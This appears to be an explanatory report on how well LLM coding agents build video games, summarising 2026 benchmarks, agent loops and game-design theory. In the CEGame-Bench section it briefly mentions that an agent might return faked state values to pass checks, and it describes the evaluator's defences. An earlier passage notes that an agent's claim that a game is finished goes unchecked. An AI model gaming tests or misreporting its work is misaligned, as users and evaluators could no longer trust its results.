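# Limits of language models on long creative projects such as game development

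## What makes building a game a long and structured creative task?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Software companies now build these models into agents, which repeatedly call tools such as a file editor, a compiler or a web browser, read the results and continue from there. Agents do many small programming and design jobs well, and in late 2026 they can turn a single written request into a small game that people enjoy. They are less reliable when a project has many parts that must keep working together, as a complete video game does. Such a game combines code with pictures, sound, level layouts and many adjustable numbers, and the result has to be something people want to play.

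Researchers have offered several explanations for the difficulty. An agent can consider only a limited amount of text at once, it may plan badly, and it may miss faults in its own work. To weigh these explanations, readers need to know something about how an agent works and how the parts of a game depend on each other.

### How an agent works

The model only reads and writes text, as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The software around the model, called the harness, does everything else. It supplies the model's tools, manages the text the model receives and runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

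When a user asks Codex to make a game character jump higher, the harness combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as opening the file that controls the character. If it requests the file, the harness opens it, adds its contents to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. Later tool calls might change a number in the file and then start the game to check that it still runs. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, such as a report that the jump is now higher. No separate step checks whether the message is true, so if the model reports that a game is finished, control returns to the user even if it isn't.

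Codex resends the whole history with every call, so the prompt keeps growing. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth call sends 200,000, and all hundred together send about 10 million. Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by storing their work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt. The harder limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one call, including its own output. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares it to a working memory, as distinct from the model's much larger training data.

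A long run therefore needs compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary so that work can continue within the window. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction* documents, this happens by default once the input passes 150,000 tokens, which the imaginary run above would reach after 75 steps. The system instructs the model to write down the state of the work, the next steps and anything it has learned, because the raw history may no longer be available. It then drops the history and continues from the summary. OpenAI's method, as Bolin describes it, produces a shorter list of items, one of which is an encrypted record that users cannot read. With either method, a decision from the first hour survives only if the compacted history includes it or the agent has saved it to a file that it can reopen. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters in practice,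 and how much long histories distract models even before the window is full.

### The parts of a game

Beneath its graphics, a game consists of rules and a game state. The state is everything the program must track at a given moment, such as where the character stands, how much health remains, and which doors are open. The rules determine how the state changes when the player acts or time passes. Fabricatore's *Gameplay and Game Mechanics Design* describes play as a repeating cycle in which the player gives an input, the virtual world changes, and the player decides what to do next based on what the game shows.

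Most of what a developer makes serves that cycle. Controls connect keys and buttons to actions. Art, animation and sound convey what has happened, and the interface displays information that the scene cannot, such as a score. Levels arrange obstacles and goals in space. Numbers for speed, damage, prices and time limits set the difficulty, and designers use the word "balance" for how well those numbers work together. A save system writes the game's state to disk and restores it later.

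A game engine is software such as Godot, Unity or Unreal Engine that supplies the common machinery for rendering (drawing the picture), physics, input and scene management. Godot's makers describe their open-source engine as a set of common tools that developers would otherwise have to build themselves. A game in Godot is a tree of nodes, which Godot's *Nodes and Scenes* describes as small building blocks that can display an image, play a sound or act as a camera. The developer groups nodes into scenes, and a scene can be a character, a menu or a whole level. Nodes communicate through signals, so the health bar can shorten when the character is injured.

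Game developers have to connect the parts of a project themselves, because the engine doesn't do it for them. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents build whole games in Godot, lists the parts that must be present and linked before a project will run as a game: a starting scene, scripts, pictures and sounds, interface elements, a mapping from keys to actions, and configuration files. Even a correct script for an enemy does nothing if no scene loads it.

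### Core loops and the MDA framework

Designers have long argued that what the player does over and over gives a game its identity. In *The Core Mechanic*, adapted from a 2004 essay, Zimmerman uses "core mechanic" for the action or set of actions that players repeat as they move through a game. The industry has used the related term "core loop" since about 2010. Arrias Weiller (2026), in *It's all a Skinner box?*, defines it as the cycle of the most repeated actions and their effects. Short loops also nest inside longer ones. In a platformer, a game of running and jumping between platforms, the player spots a gap, jumps, lands and looks for the next gap. Dozens of these cycles make up one level, and finishing a level is itself a slower cycle.

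Arrias Weiller tested how much the effects of a player's actions matter. One group of 55 people played a small travel game with 24 main choices, in which choices that most of the development team considered morally right led to good outcomes. A second group of 54 played a version that reversed the outcomes of 11 of those choices, both in the story and in the player's standing. The first group reported a better experience overall. Both groups did the same thing, reading a situation and picking one of two options, so an action's outcome seems to be as much a part of the core loop as the action.

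*MDA*, by Hunicke, LeBlanc and Zubek, is the best-known account of how a game's rules produce the player's experience. It grew out of a workshop at the Game Developers Conference between 2001 and 2004. The letters stand for mechanics, dynamics and aesthetics. Mechanics are the game's components at the level of data and algorithms. Dynamics are how those components behave while the game runs, as they respond to the player and to each other. Aesthetics are the emotional responses the designer hopes to produce in the player, such as a sense of challenge, discovery or fellowship.

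Hunicke and colleagues use the board game Monopoly as their main illustration. Rent, one of its mechanics, creates a dynamic in which the leaders can charge the others more and more, while the poor get poorer. This affects the game's aesthetics, because tension fades once only one or two players still have a stake in the outcome. A designer could add a tax on the rich, but if the tax takes complicated arithmetic, players may lose track of who is winning and become less involved for that reason. The designer can directly change only the mechanics, which shape the dynamics, which in turn shape the player's experience. Hunicke and colleagues therefore end their analysis with tuning, in which the designer plays the game, adjusts the numbers and plays again.

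Zimmerman's studio did this with *LOOP*, a game about catching butterflies by drawing circles around them with the mouse. In the first prototype, players could only draw lines. Later the team moved the game's adjustable numbers into a text file, including speed limits of 1.2 for a snail and 12 for a killer bee. The designers had to try the alternatives to decide whether the player should have to clear the whole screen and whether there should be a time limit.

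Rules also combine in ways that are hard to predict from reading them one at a time. Fabricatore gives the example of the shooting game *Quake*, which has separate rules for jumping and for the push of an explosion. A player who jumps and then fires a rocket at the ground rises higher than any normal jump allows and can land on otherwise unreachable ledges.

### One rule in a small platformer

In a hypothetical platformer, the character can jump across a gap three tiles wide and has one special move, a dash. Pressing a second key in mid-air makes the character dash four tiles further and spends one charge. The character can hold two charges, and touching a crystal restores one. A jump therefore covers seven tiles with one dash and eleven with two. The designer has drawn some six-tile gaps, which take one dash, and a ten-tile chasm, which takes two.

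The rule fits in a sentence, but most of the game has to agree with it.

| Part of the game | What has to be true for the dash to work |
|---|---|
| Controls | The key starts a dash if a charge remains and has no effect otherwise |
| Animation and sound | The dash effect plays when the character dashes, and only then |
| On-screen counter | The number of lit icons equals the number of charges left |
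| Level design | The player can have enough charges on arrival to cross every gap on the way to the exit |
| Difficulty | Crystals are common enough to forgive a mistake and rare enough to make a charge worth saving |
| Save file | The number of charges goes into the file and comes back on loading |

Suppose the game turns out too easy, and the designer lowers the maximum from two charges to one by changing one number in one file. The code still compiles and the game starts without an error, but the character can now cover only seven tiles, so nobody can cross the ten-tile chasm and finish the level. The counter still draws two icons, one of which never lights up. A player who loads an old save may start with two charges in a game that allows one.

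The save file can also go wrong when the developer first adds the dash. In the example in Godot's *Saving games*, the developer lists by hand each value that an object should store, and one object's list has eighteen entries, including its position and experience points. On loading, the program deletes the existing objects, creates new ones and fills in the listed values. If the developer adds the dash but leaves its charges off that list, every loaded character gets the default of two, so a player can spend both charges, save, and reload to get them back. Saving now fails to preserve the character's state, even though the saving code has not changed. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks a feature that worked before.

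### Three senses of coherence

People who complain that an agent's large piece of work is incoherent may mean any of three things, and the dash helps distinguish them.

Fidelity to the request means that the game matches the specification, the written description of what to build. If the specification describes a dash that uses up a charge and the agent builds one that uses none, the game fails on fidelity, even if its levels suit that dash very well.

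The parts of a game are consistent when they agree with each other. A counter with two icons is inconsistent with a rule that allows one charge, whatever the specification asked for. Hunicke and colleagues describe something similar as "systematic coherence", which a game has when it satisfies conflicting constraints and its parts relate to each other as a whole.

Unity of the player's experience is harder to define. A game can follow its specification exactly, contain no contradictions, and have parts that each work on their own, yet still feel disjointed. For example, crystals may be so rare that players hoard their charges and walk everywhere, while the music and scenery suit a race.

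### Bounded and long-horizon tasks

Adding the dash to a working platformer is a bounded task because it is a single change with a clear end point and a direct test. The tester presses the key and checks that the character moves four tiles and the counter drops by one. Building the whole platformer from a description is a long-horizon task, with many dependent steps and early choices that constrain later ones. The length of the dash limits how wide the gaps can be, and the gaps shape the levels. If a developer shortens the dash after drawing twenty levels, they have to check all of them again.

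For *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), Bai, Jian and colleagues asked agents to build 108 browser games, each from an empty folder and a specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words. The specifications are based on a model from Guardiola's *The Gameplay Loop* (2016), in which a game consists of recurring cycles of objectives, actions, changes of state and feedback. Runs averaged about 1,000 calls to the model, and the median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the agent. The longest run used 14,407 calls and 2.13 billion tokens, or about 148,000 tokens per call.

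Building a game is difficult partly because it is long, but also because mistakes spread and can stay hidden for a long time. A thousand unrelated corrections to a thousand files would also take a thousand calls or more, but a mistake in one would not affect the others. The designer Daniel Cook wrote in a set of slides on modelling games that "games spend most of their development broken". Nobody can play from start to finish until the levels, the controls and the win condition all exist, so a poor early choice may show up only when much else depends on it. Agents score lower on whole games than on single changes, although the tests differ in other ways besides length.

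### Why researchers use games as a test

A game is a creative work that runs on a computer, so many of its faults are matters of fact, such as whether a key works or whether the player can reach the exit. A static check, which inspects the code without running the game, catches some of these faults. Many others require playtesting, in which a person or program runs the game and acts as a player would. Luo and colleagues list unresponsive controls, faulty collisions, enemies that never move and unreachable goals among the failures that appear only during play. They replay recorded mouse and keyboard input in each finished game and judge the footage, which lets them test games that have little in common with the same procedure.

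Other questions about a game have no such answer. Hunicke and colleagues point out that there is no formula for the ingredients and proportions that will produce fun, and that people enjoy games for different reasons. Players enjoy the party game Charades mostly for fellowship, and *Quake* for challenge, competition and sensation. Bai and colleagues observe that a game can pass every test of its code and still be boring, so they had people play two games built to the same specification, without knowing which agent had made which, and vote for the better one. These votes record preferences, and a different group of players might vote differently.

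## How well do agents handle single, well-defined game-development tasks?

In 2026, agents complete many single changes to an existing game correctly but get many others wrong, including some that look finished. Four research groups measured this by giving agents a project, asking for one change and running tests the agents had not seen.

*GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) contains 333 tasks based on YouTube and web tutorials for Godot. Each tutorial came with a finished project that provided a working answer for comparison. An agent drafted the tasks and eight people reviewed them. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rewrite, in C++, working features that were removed from nine Unreal Engine 5 projects. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) focuses on gameplay rules in Godot, such as how a guard chases an intruder. *UnityBench-Mini3D*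 (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks from Unity experts that cover scenes, animation, physics, visual effects and interfaces.

| Source | Published | Tasks | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | ICML conference, 2026 | 333 in Godot | Tasks solved | 53.8%, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Che and colleagues | September 2026 | 72 in Godot | Tasks solved | 52.8%, Claude Opus 5 |
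| La and colleagues | July 2026, revised November 2026 | 110 in Unreal Engine | Tasks solved | 46.4%, Claude Fable 5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | November 2026 | 77 in Unity | Average share of a task's tests passed | 72.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol |

The Unity score looks much better partly because it includes partial credit. An agent that passes nine of a task's ten tests earns 90% on that benchmark and zero on the other three benchmarks.

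### One task from request to test

One of the easy Unity tasks involves a compass in a first-person shooter. A strip marked with directions scrolls sideways as the player turns, and the middle of the strip should show which way the player is facing. The starting project contains the strip, its picture and the scrolling code, but the directions are wrong.

The request names the script to fix and allows changes only to its direction calculation and a calibration number. The strip should show north when the player faces along the game world's positive Z axis, east for positive X, and west for negative X. The agent must leave the scrolling code alone and make the smallest clear change that works.

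To fix the compass, an agent has to work out how the script converts the player's rotation into a position on the strip, then correct the conversion. When the agent stops, the evaluation system reimports the project, checks that it compiles, adds the hidden tests and runs them. Six tests compare the compass with the true directions, with the allowed error falling from six degrees in the first test to one degree in the last. A compass that is 2.5 degrees off passes four of the six and scores 67%.

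Testing several directions matters because, if a strip scrolled the wrong way, an agent could adjust the calibration number until north was right and still leave east and west swapped. But all six tests measure direction, and none directly checks that the compass still scrolls smoothly, which is also part of the request.

### Code that runs and still breaks the rules

Agents now rarely fail because their code won't compile. La and colleagues graded 1,210 submissions from eleven combinations of model, effort setting and harness, and 24 failed to compile. In the Unity tests, compilation errors ended about 2% of runs. Most failing programs start normally and then do something wrong.

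Che and colleagues designed their tests to catch such mistakes. A game engine advances the game in small steps called ticks, often 60 per second, and their evaluator checks the rules at every tick. In one task, an enemy must cross a walled arena without touching a wall. A test that checked only the end of the run would accept an enemy that reached the goal but touched a wall along the way.

The evaluator also tests situations that the agent can't preview. In another task, the agent rebuilds the movement code of a character who should climb low steps from any direction but not tall obstacles. The agent can preview one example, in which the character approaches a single step from one side. In a hidden scenario, the character approaches from the opposite side, and a wall further along the path is too high to climb. The request covers both situations, and code that handles only the previewed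 one will fail.

Solutions often passed the previewed scenarios but failed the full task. Claude Opus 5, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 100% of the previewed scenarios but solved only 52.8% of the tasks. Across all twenty combinations of model and harness, 74.3% of the failed scenarios involved a solution that ran but broke a required rule. To see how much the extra scenarios mattered, Che and colleagues rescored 488 failing solutions from half of the tasks. Of these, 418 passed when scored on the preview alone, and 64 passed when scored on all the scenarios but only by how each run ended.

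Multiplayer games add another way to fail because one computer, the server, holds the official state of the game while each player's computer keeps its own copy. La and colleagues therefore ran tests at several levels, from single functions up to full game sessions. In 71 of the 110 tasks, the full sessions included connected players. Of 493 submissions that passed every narrower test, 209 failed in a full session. One task asked agents to build a cycle of fighting rounds and shopping breaks for a cooperative survival game. Five of the eleven combinations passed nine of that task's ten tests, but none passed the test that plays a two-round match. In six submissions, a player's copy of the game started a break that only the server was allowed to start.

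These agents could compile their code but had instructions not to run the Unreal editor or any tests, so they couldn't watch a match to find problems. The restriction probably lowered their scores, but it can't fully explain this kind of failure. Che and colleagues let agents run the game freely, and the agents started the engine in 99% of sessions, but even the best one left almost half of the tasks unsolved.

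### Tasks that depend on what the game looks like

Chi and colleagues sorted their tasks by skill. Eight agents solved, on average, 51.4% of the game logic tasks, 38.4% of the 3D graphics tasks, 33.0% of the 2D graphics tasks and 32.0% of the user interface tasks. One 2D task requires a character with sixteen animations, each using all 16 or 17 pictures in its matching set. In tasks like this, agents frequently chose the wrong pictures, such as walking frames for an attack.

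The researchers tested whether agents would do better if they could see their work by giving them two aids. One was a tool that returns a screenshot of the Godot editor, and the other was a set of instructions for recording the running game as a video, which agents usually split into still images. GPT-5.4 solved 41.1% of the tasks with neither aid and 52.0% with both, while its median cost per task rose from $0.16 to $0.52. The researchers also tested each aid separately with three smaller models.

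| Model, in its maker's own harness | Neither | Screenshots | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% | 15.6% | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.9% | 37.8% | 43.2% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.4% | 45.4% | 46.9% | 44.1% |

Video alone gave the best result for all three models. Unlike a screenshot of the editor, it shows movement and the view through the game's own camera. Adding screenshots to the video lowered every score slightly, and Chi and colleagues do not explain why.

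Zhou and colleagues found no such benefit in Unity. When they removed image input from GPT-5.6 Sol and from Kimi K3, which they tested in two harnesses, scores rose by 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points. The GPT-5.6 Sol runs may also have lost a connection to the engine, which would confound that comparison. The two findings are compatible, because the Unity agents seldom looked at their work even when they could. Visual tools made up less than 8% of their calls, whereas the Godot agents had explicit instructions to check their changes with images. Unity also stores much of a scene as text, so an agent can read an object's position without seeing it.

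Chi and colleagues' analysis of failed attempts gives reason to doubt the claim in their ICML summary that the agents' difficulties come primarily from poor visual understanding. A language model classified the failures of the four best combinations, and could give each attempt more than one label. In 63.4% of the failures, a node (one of Godot's building blocks) was missing or in the wrong place in the tree, while 15.3% involved a wrong picture or other visual asset. In one attempt at a rain effect, GPT-5.4 wrote the correct line to make each drop trigger a splash, but attached it to the rain's material instead of the node that emits the drops. It could have avoided this mistake by knowing Godot better, without needing to see the effect.

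The Unity results were similar. Agents did best on particles and shaders, which are visual effects, with an average score of 71.1%, and worst on scene construction, at 44.3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an effect often needs changes to a single script or component, while a scene contains many connected objects that must all be placed correctly. Agents did no better when they had to operate the editor as a person does, using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The best score was then 23.1%.

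### Why bounded tasks are easier

The compass task avoids several difficulties of building a whole game. Someone has already decided how the strip looks and scrolls. The request names the file to change and the directions that have to be right. A test can turn the player and read the compass without playing the rest of the game. Mistakes also have little time to spread, because every task starts from its own copy of a project and no later work builds on a faulty compass.

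None of the four studies measures these advantages separately, but Che and colleagues show how results change as tasks become less self-contained. Their simplest tasks isolate one behaviour in a tiny game, the middle group combines several interacting behaviours, and the largest tasks are part of existing projects.

| | One behaviour | Several interacting behaviours | Existing project |
|---|---|---|---|
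| Average lines of code in the game | 316 | 421 | 17,599 |
| Average lines in a correct solution | 63 | 136 | 316 |
| Solved by Claude Opus 5 | 61.9% | 53.6% | 43.5% |
| Solved by Qwen 3.8 Max | 61.9% | 50.0% | 21.7% |
| Solved by Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 42.9% | 13.0% |

Performance declined in the same order for all twelve models that the researchers ran in Claude Code. An agent working in an existing project doesn't have to invent an architecture, but it does have to understand the one already there. The stair-climbing task is set in such a project, and part of the required behaviour is deliberately left out of its instructions, so the agent has to reconstruct it from the surrounding code. Agents made many more calls to read files in these projects than in the small games. The correct solutions are also about five times as long as in the simplest group, so project size can't account for the whole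 decline.

Average scores in the Unity tests also fell with difficulty, from 80.9% on easy tasks to 55.6% on medium ones and 35.2% on hard ones. Easy tasks include fixing a compass and setting up an automatic door, while hard ones include building a house from a floor plan and making an aircraft take off and land.

### Do agents succeed at bounded tasks?

Agents generally do well on easy tasks when scoring gives partial credit. In the Unity tests, 22 of 32 combinations of model and harness scored above 80% on the easy tasks. The evidence is much weaker if success means that a developer can ask once and rely on the result. In the Unreal tests, 43 of the 110 tasks went unsolved by any combination. Claude Fable 5 led with 46.4%, but its lead over GPT-5.5 (34.5%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (31.8%) was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

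Some of these tasks are also harder than ordinary requests. Che and colleagues discarded behaviours that an agent could write straight from the instructions, and kept only tasks in which a solution with common mistakes would fail. The missing Unreal features are large for single changes, and the reference solutions add a median of 389 lines. Difficulty does not account for the weak results on tutorial tasks, although the models tested on them are older. Chi and colleagues call those tasks "relatively simple by design", and the median reference solution changed 48.5 lines.

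An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Che and colleagues ran Qwen 3.8 Max three times on every task. It solved 45.4% of them on an average attempt, 62.5% at least once and 27.8% all three times. Asking again therefore helps a good deal if the developer can recognise a correct solution, but not if they accept the first version that runs.

The harness also makes a large difference. In the Unity tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 38.7% in OpenCode, a general-purpose harness, and 65.0% in DeepSeek's own harness. When Zhou and colleagues removed the special Unity tools from another harness, the scores of three models fell by 2.0 to 7.4 points.

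Internet access can inflate scores on tasks from public projects. Che and colleagues reran their existing-project tasks with internet access for five combinations of model and harness. Four of them found the original source code, and all four scored higher than they had offline. Che and colleagues blocked internet access for their main results, as did La and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues.

None of the four tests includes Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which led two of the tests, came out in July 2026. In the same harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from solving 25.0% of GameLogicBench tasks in its April 2026 version to 41.7% in its August version. The models available in December may well do better than any in these tables, but these tests can't show by how much.

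## How much of a complete game can an agent deliver from a specification?

An agent that starts from a specification and an empty project nearly always delivers a game that runs. If the specification is a few sentences long, the best agents also deliver most of the features it lists. They do much worse with a detailed design document, and in the strictest test so far an automatic player reached the ending in 16% of runs.

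Most of this evidence comes from three tests that appeared in June, August and October 2026. All three run the finished games instead of only reading their code. They score different things, so a game that scores 40% in one may be better than a game that scores 60% in another.

### Small, polished games in Godot

In the June test, Luo and colleagues asked agents for 140 two-dimensional games in 15 families, including platformers, card games and visual novels. A typical specification fills about two pages. One describes a dark-fantasy battle on a grid between a small squad and a larger enemy force. The squad members need different abilities, the battlefields need obstacles or hazards, and the game has to lead from a title screen through a briefing and a battle to a result screen. The agent gets two hours, a library of free art and an instruction to build something good enough to publish.

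The agent must submit one to ten demonstrations with the game. Each is a list of timed clicks and key presses that shows the game working, and it can begin in a prepared situation, such as a battle the player has almost won. The evaluation software replays each demonstration in a fresh copy of the game, records the screen, and sends two frames per second to GPT-5.5, which checks them against up to 24 requirements that the agent has never seen. For the grid battle, one requirement is a squad with at least three kinds of unit whose differences affect the player's tactics.

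The requirements fall into four groups. Mechanics covers the basic rules, and content depth covers variety and progression. Functional visuals covers whether a player can tell what is going on, and art covers whether the game looks like a designed product. The score combines them as follows:

Score = build × (0.15 × mechanics + 0.35 × content depth + 0.15 × functional visuals + 0.35 × art)

"Build" is 1 if the project starts and the software can read at least one demonstration. Otherwise, both "Build" and the score are 0.

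| Model and harness | Overall | Mechanics | Content depth | Functional visuals | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 41.5% | 55.3% | 39.5% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 39.5% | 54.4% | 38.6% | 41.8% | 32.9% |
| Kimi K2.6, Kimi Code | 30.7% | 39.8% | 28.1% | 33.7% | 28.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Claude Code | 24.1% | 32.3% | 22.6% | 27.5% | 20.7% |
| GLM-5.1, Code Buddy | 18.3% | 25.2% | 17.8% | 21.1% | 14.6% |
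| MiniMax-M2.7, Code Buddy | 11.0% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The five best configurations all scored highest on mechanics and lower on content and art. Agents could often make units move and attack, but they less often supplied enough battles, enemies and finished screens for a whole game. The weights explain little of the low total, since Claude Opus 4.7 would have scored 43.6% with equal weights.

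Full credit requires publishable quality, so the total doesn't measure the share of requested features that worked. In the grid battle, movement that works perfectly earns at most half credit if the units are plain geometric shapes, so some of the missing points reflect plain graphics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score is also weak evidence about its games, because the model often failed to supply usable demonstrations.

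The judge was probably not too harsh. When people scored a small sample of Kimi K2.6's games from the same recordings, their average was 22.7%, compared with the judge's 26.0%. Agents also chose what to show in the short recordings, so faults that appeared only outside them did not lower the scores.

### Short requests for browser games

The August test, the GameGen part of *GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), gives agents far less text and far more freedom. Most of its 97 requests are only a few sentences long, and 44 are for 3D games. The request for the puzzle game 2048 describes sliding and merging numbered tiles with the arrow keys, a score display, and messages for winning and losing. The agent starts in an empty folder, chooses its own tools and makes its own pictures and sounds. All 15 models worked in Claude Code.

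The researchers wrote their checklists after the models had finished. For each game, an agent listed every feature in the 15 versions, and people merged the entries and sorted them into core and bonus features. Another agent looked for each feature in the code, tried to trigger it in the running game, and gave credit only if it worked. Completeness is the score for core features, and richness the score for bonus features.

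For 2048, the ten core items include merging equal tiles and ending the game when no move remains. The twelve bonus items include touch controls and restoring the board after the player reloads the page. The request mentions neither restoring the board nor saving the high score, yet a saved high score is a core item. Completeness therefore depends on what agents usually build for a request as well as what the request says. If most agents left out a difficult feature, it could have ended up on the bonus list, which would make the completeness scores look better.

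| Model | Completeness | Richness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.4 | 72.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.2 | 62.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.2 | 56.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.6 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0 | 42.8 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 58.4 | 30.8 |
| Average of all 15 models | 77.5 | 46.1 |

Every model scored lower on richness, which measures how far an agent develops a thin idea without being told to. This matters to someone who writes two sentences and hopes for a full game. A plain 2048 that does everything in the request would lose most of the richness points, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed to follow the request. Newer models develop ideas further. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, richness rose by 22.4 points and completeness by 10.0.

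Chen and colleagues also counted features that were in the code but failed, or only partly worked, when the evaluator tried them. These made up 2,293 of 43,081 results, or 5.3%. The rate was 17.3% for Seed 2.1 Pro but 0.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, so in these small browser games a feature written by one of the best models almost always worked. In 56% of the 2,293 cases the game failed to load or crashed, and in another 16% it moved into the wrong state. In most of the rest, it gave the player too little feedback or none.

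A keyword search of the evaluation reports also found overlapping, clipped or misplaced interface elements in 15.2% of all games and in 10.3% of those by Claude Opus 5. Average completeness was 8.8 points lower for 3D games than for 2D games. Visual quality, as rated by people, was only 2.4 points lower, so the 3D games looked almost as good but had fewer working features.

### A design document as a contract

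Neither of these tests checks whether a player can get from the first screen to the ending. In *From Code to Playable Systems*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) made that central to CEGame-Bench, the October test. It has 50 single-player games, ten each for the engines Defold, Godot, Roblox Studio, Unity and Unreal Engine. The agent has one hour and starts with a fifteen-section design document, a manual for the engine's tools, and a project that contains art and sound but no game.

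The design document fixes what the player experiences, including the levels, the rules and the exact numbers, while the agent decides how to organise the code. One or more hidden checks test each requirement, and each game has an average of 47 checks.

Agents may write the same game in completely different ways, so the contract requires every game to provide a small, common state interface that lets the evaluator observe it. One function returns named values, such as the number of charges a character has left. One command restarts the game, and another loads a particular situation, such as the start of the third level. The evaluator uses these to prepare a test and read the result, but it has to perform every player action with real input, such as a key press sent through the engine.

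An agent might try to cheat by returning the values needed to pass the evaluation. To prevent this, the evaluator compares each value with independent evidence, such as the picture on the screen, a log entry or a related value. It also varies its inputs and timing, and tries actions the game should not allow.

One of the games, *Driftfolk Chronicle*, has a dash much like the hypothetical platformer's. Dong and colleagues show how sentences about the dash become checks.

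| Rule in the design document | What the evaluator checks | Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift makes the character dash forwards | After the key press, the character is dashing and moves the way it faces | Mechanics | 3 |
| Each dash uses up a charge | The number of charges falls by exactly one | Mechanics | 3 |
| The player must wait 0.4 seconds between dashes | A second dash fails after 0.2 seconds and works after 0.5 | Mechanics | 2 |
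| A character without charges can't dash | With zero charges, Shift changes neither the position nor the number of charges | Mechanics | 2 |
| Charges never go above the maximum | Every reading during a ten-second recharge stays within the limit | Mechanics | 2 |
| The meter shows the remaining charges | The meter on the screen is correct within 0.2 seconds of a dash | Feedback | 1 |
| Upgrades to the maximum survive quitting | The maximum is the same after the game closes and opens again | Lifecycle | 3 |

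A video of a character dashing once would support only the first row and perhaps the meter. Checking the other rows requires exact counts, precise timing, attempts to break the rule, or a second session.

The full score is out of 100. Completeness, which covers whether the required levels, characters and other content exist, is worth 30 points. Mechanics is worth 20, and so is lifecycle, which covers endings, restarts, saves and moves between levels. Feedback and presentation are worth 10 each. The last 10 points are for integration, meaning that the project imports, compiles and opens at the right scene. For each of these six parts,

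points = W × (b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + …)

where W is the number of points available. Each p is the weighted share of passed checks in one family of related checks, and each b is the fixed share of the points that the family receives. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose the five mechanics checks on the dash form one family worth 5 of the 20 mechanics points, and their weights add up to 12. If the character can dash again immediately but everything else works, the game passes checks with a combined weight of 10 and earns 5 × 10/12, or about 4.2 points. If the only fault is that dashing doesn't use a charge, it earns 3.75.

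A game counts as fully solved only if it passes every critical check (those with a weight of 3), the evaluator can play it from the opening screen to the ending, and the required state survives a restart and a reopening. For the playthrough, which Dong and colleagues call the player journey, the evaluator can use only the player's controls. It follows a list of goals, such as clearing a room or reaching an exit, and adjusts its input as it reads the game's state, so slower animations alone don't make a game fail. If the evaluator can't finish, the game receives at most 5 of the 10 presentation points.

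### From a running build to an ending

Dong and colleagues tested seven configurations three times on each game, for a total of 1,050 runs. On every engine, the average integration score was between 8.9 and 9.7 out of 10. The four scores that depend on playing the game (completeness, mechanics, lifecycle and feedback) were much lower.

| Model and harness | Share of integration points | Share of gameplay points | Full score |
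|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 99% | 69% | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 95% | 39% | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek's own harness | 99% | 35% | 41.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 90% | 37% | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 93% | 32% | 38.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 81% | 22% | 28.1 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 87% | 23% | 27.9 |

When the games were played, GPT-6 Astra earned about twice as many points as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in its own harness. A test that only checked whether the project opened would have scored the two equally.

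The evaluator reached the ending in 16% of all runs, and 4% were fully solved. These figures are much lower than the gameplay scores partly because the evaluator can load later situations directly when it awards points, so the third level can still score even if the exit of the first is broken. In a playthrough, the evaluator can't skip ahead, and a single broken exit stops it. The average playthrough takes 39 steps. If every step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, a player would get through all 39 in about 14% of games. Real faults are not independent, but the example shows how a game can mostly work and still have no reachable ending.

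An automatic player might also fail where a patient person would succeed. Dong and colleagues guarded against this by having a second engineer write a differently organised version of every game. The two versions' scores never differed by more than 2.5 points. They also made four broken copies of each game, and the evaluator detected the fault in all 200. Engineers who directed coding agents built reference games that scored 96.4 on average, so the tasks are possible. The state interface was not the main obstacle either, because it responded correctly to an initial test in 94% of the projects.

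The results apply to autonomous work within an hour. Most agents stopped before the hour was up, so a longer limit alone would probably not have changed the results much.

### Missing content, broken rules and failed restarts

Dong and colleagues divided the 35 combinations of configuration and engine into thirds by score to see whether better agents fail differently from weaker ones. The table shows the average share of the available points in each third.

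| | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 11.7% | 35.4% | 67.6% |
| Mechanics | 12.8% | 33.0% | 61.4% |
| Feedback | 17.2% | 35.4% | 60.6% |
| Lifecycle | 17.9% | 40.1% | 55.6% |

In the lowest third, much of the game was missing. In the middle third, more of the content existed, but its rules often broke during play. The best combinations lost the largest share of their points on lifecycle.

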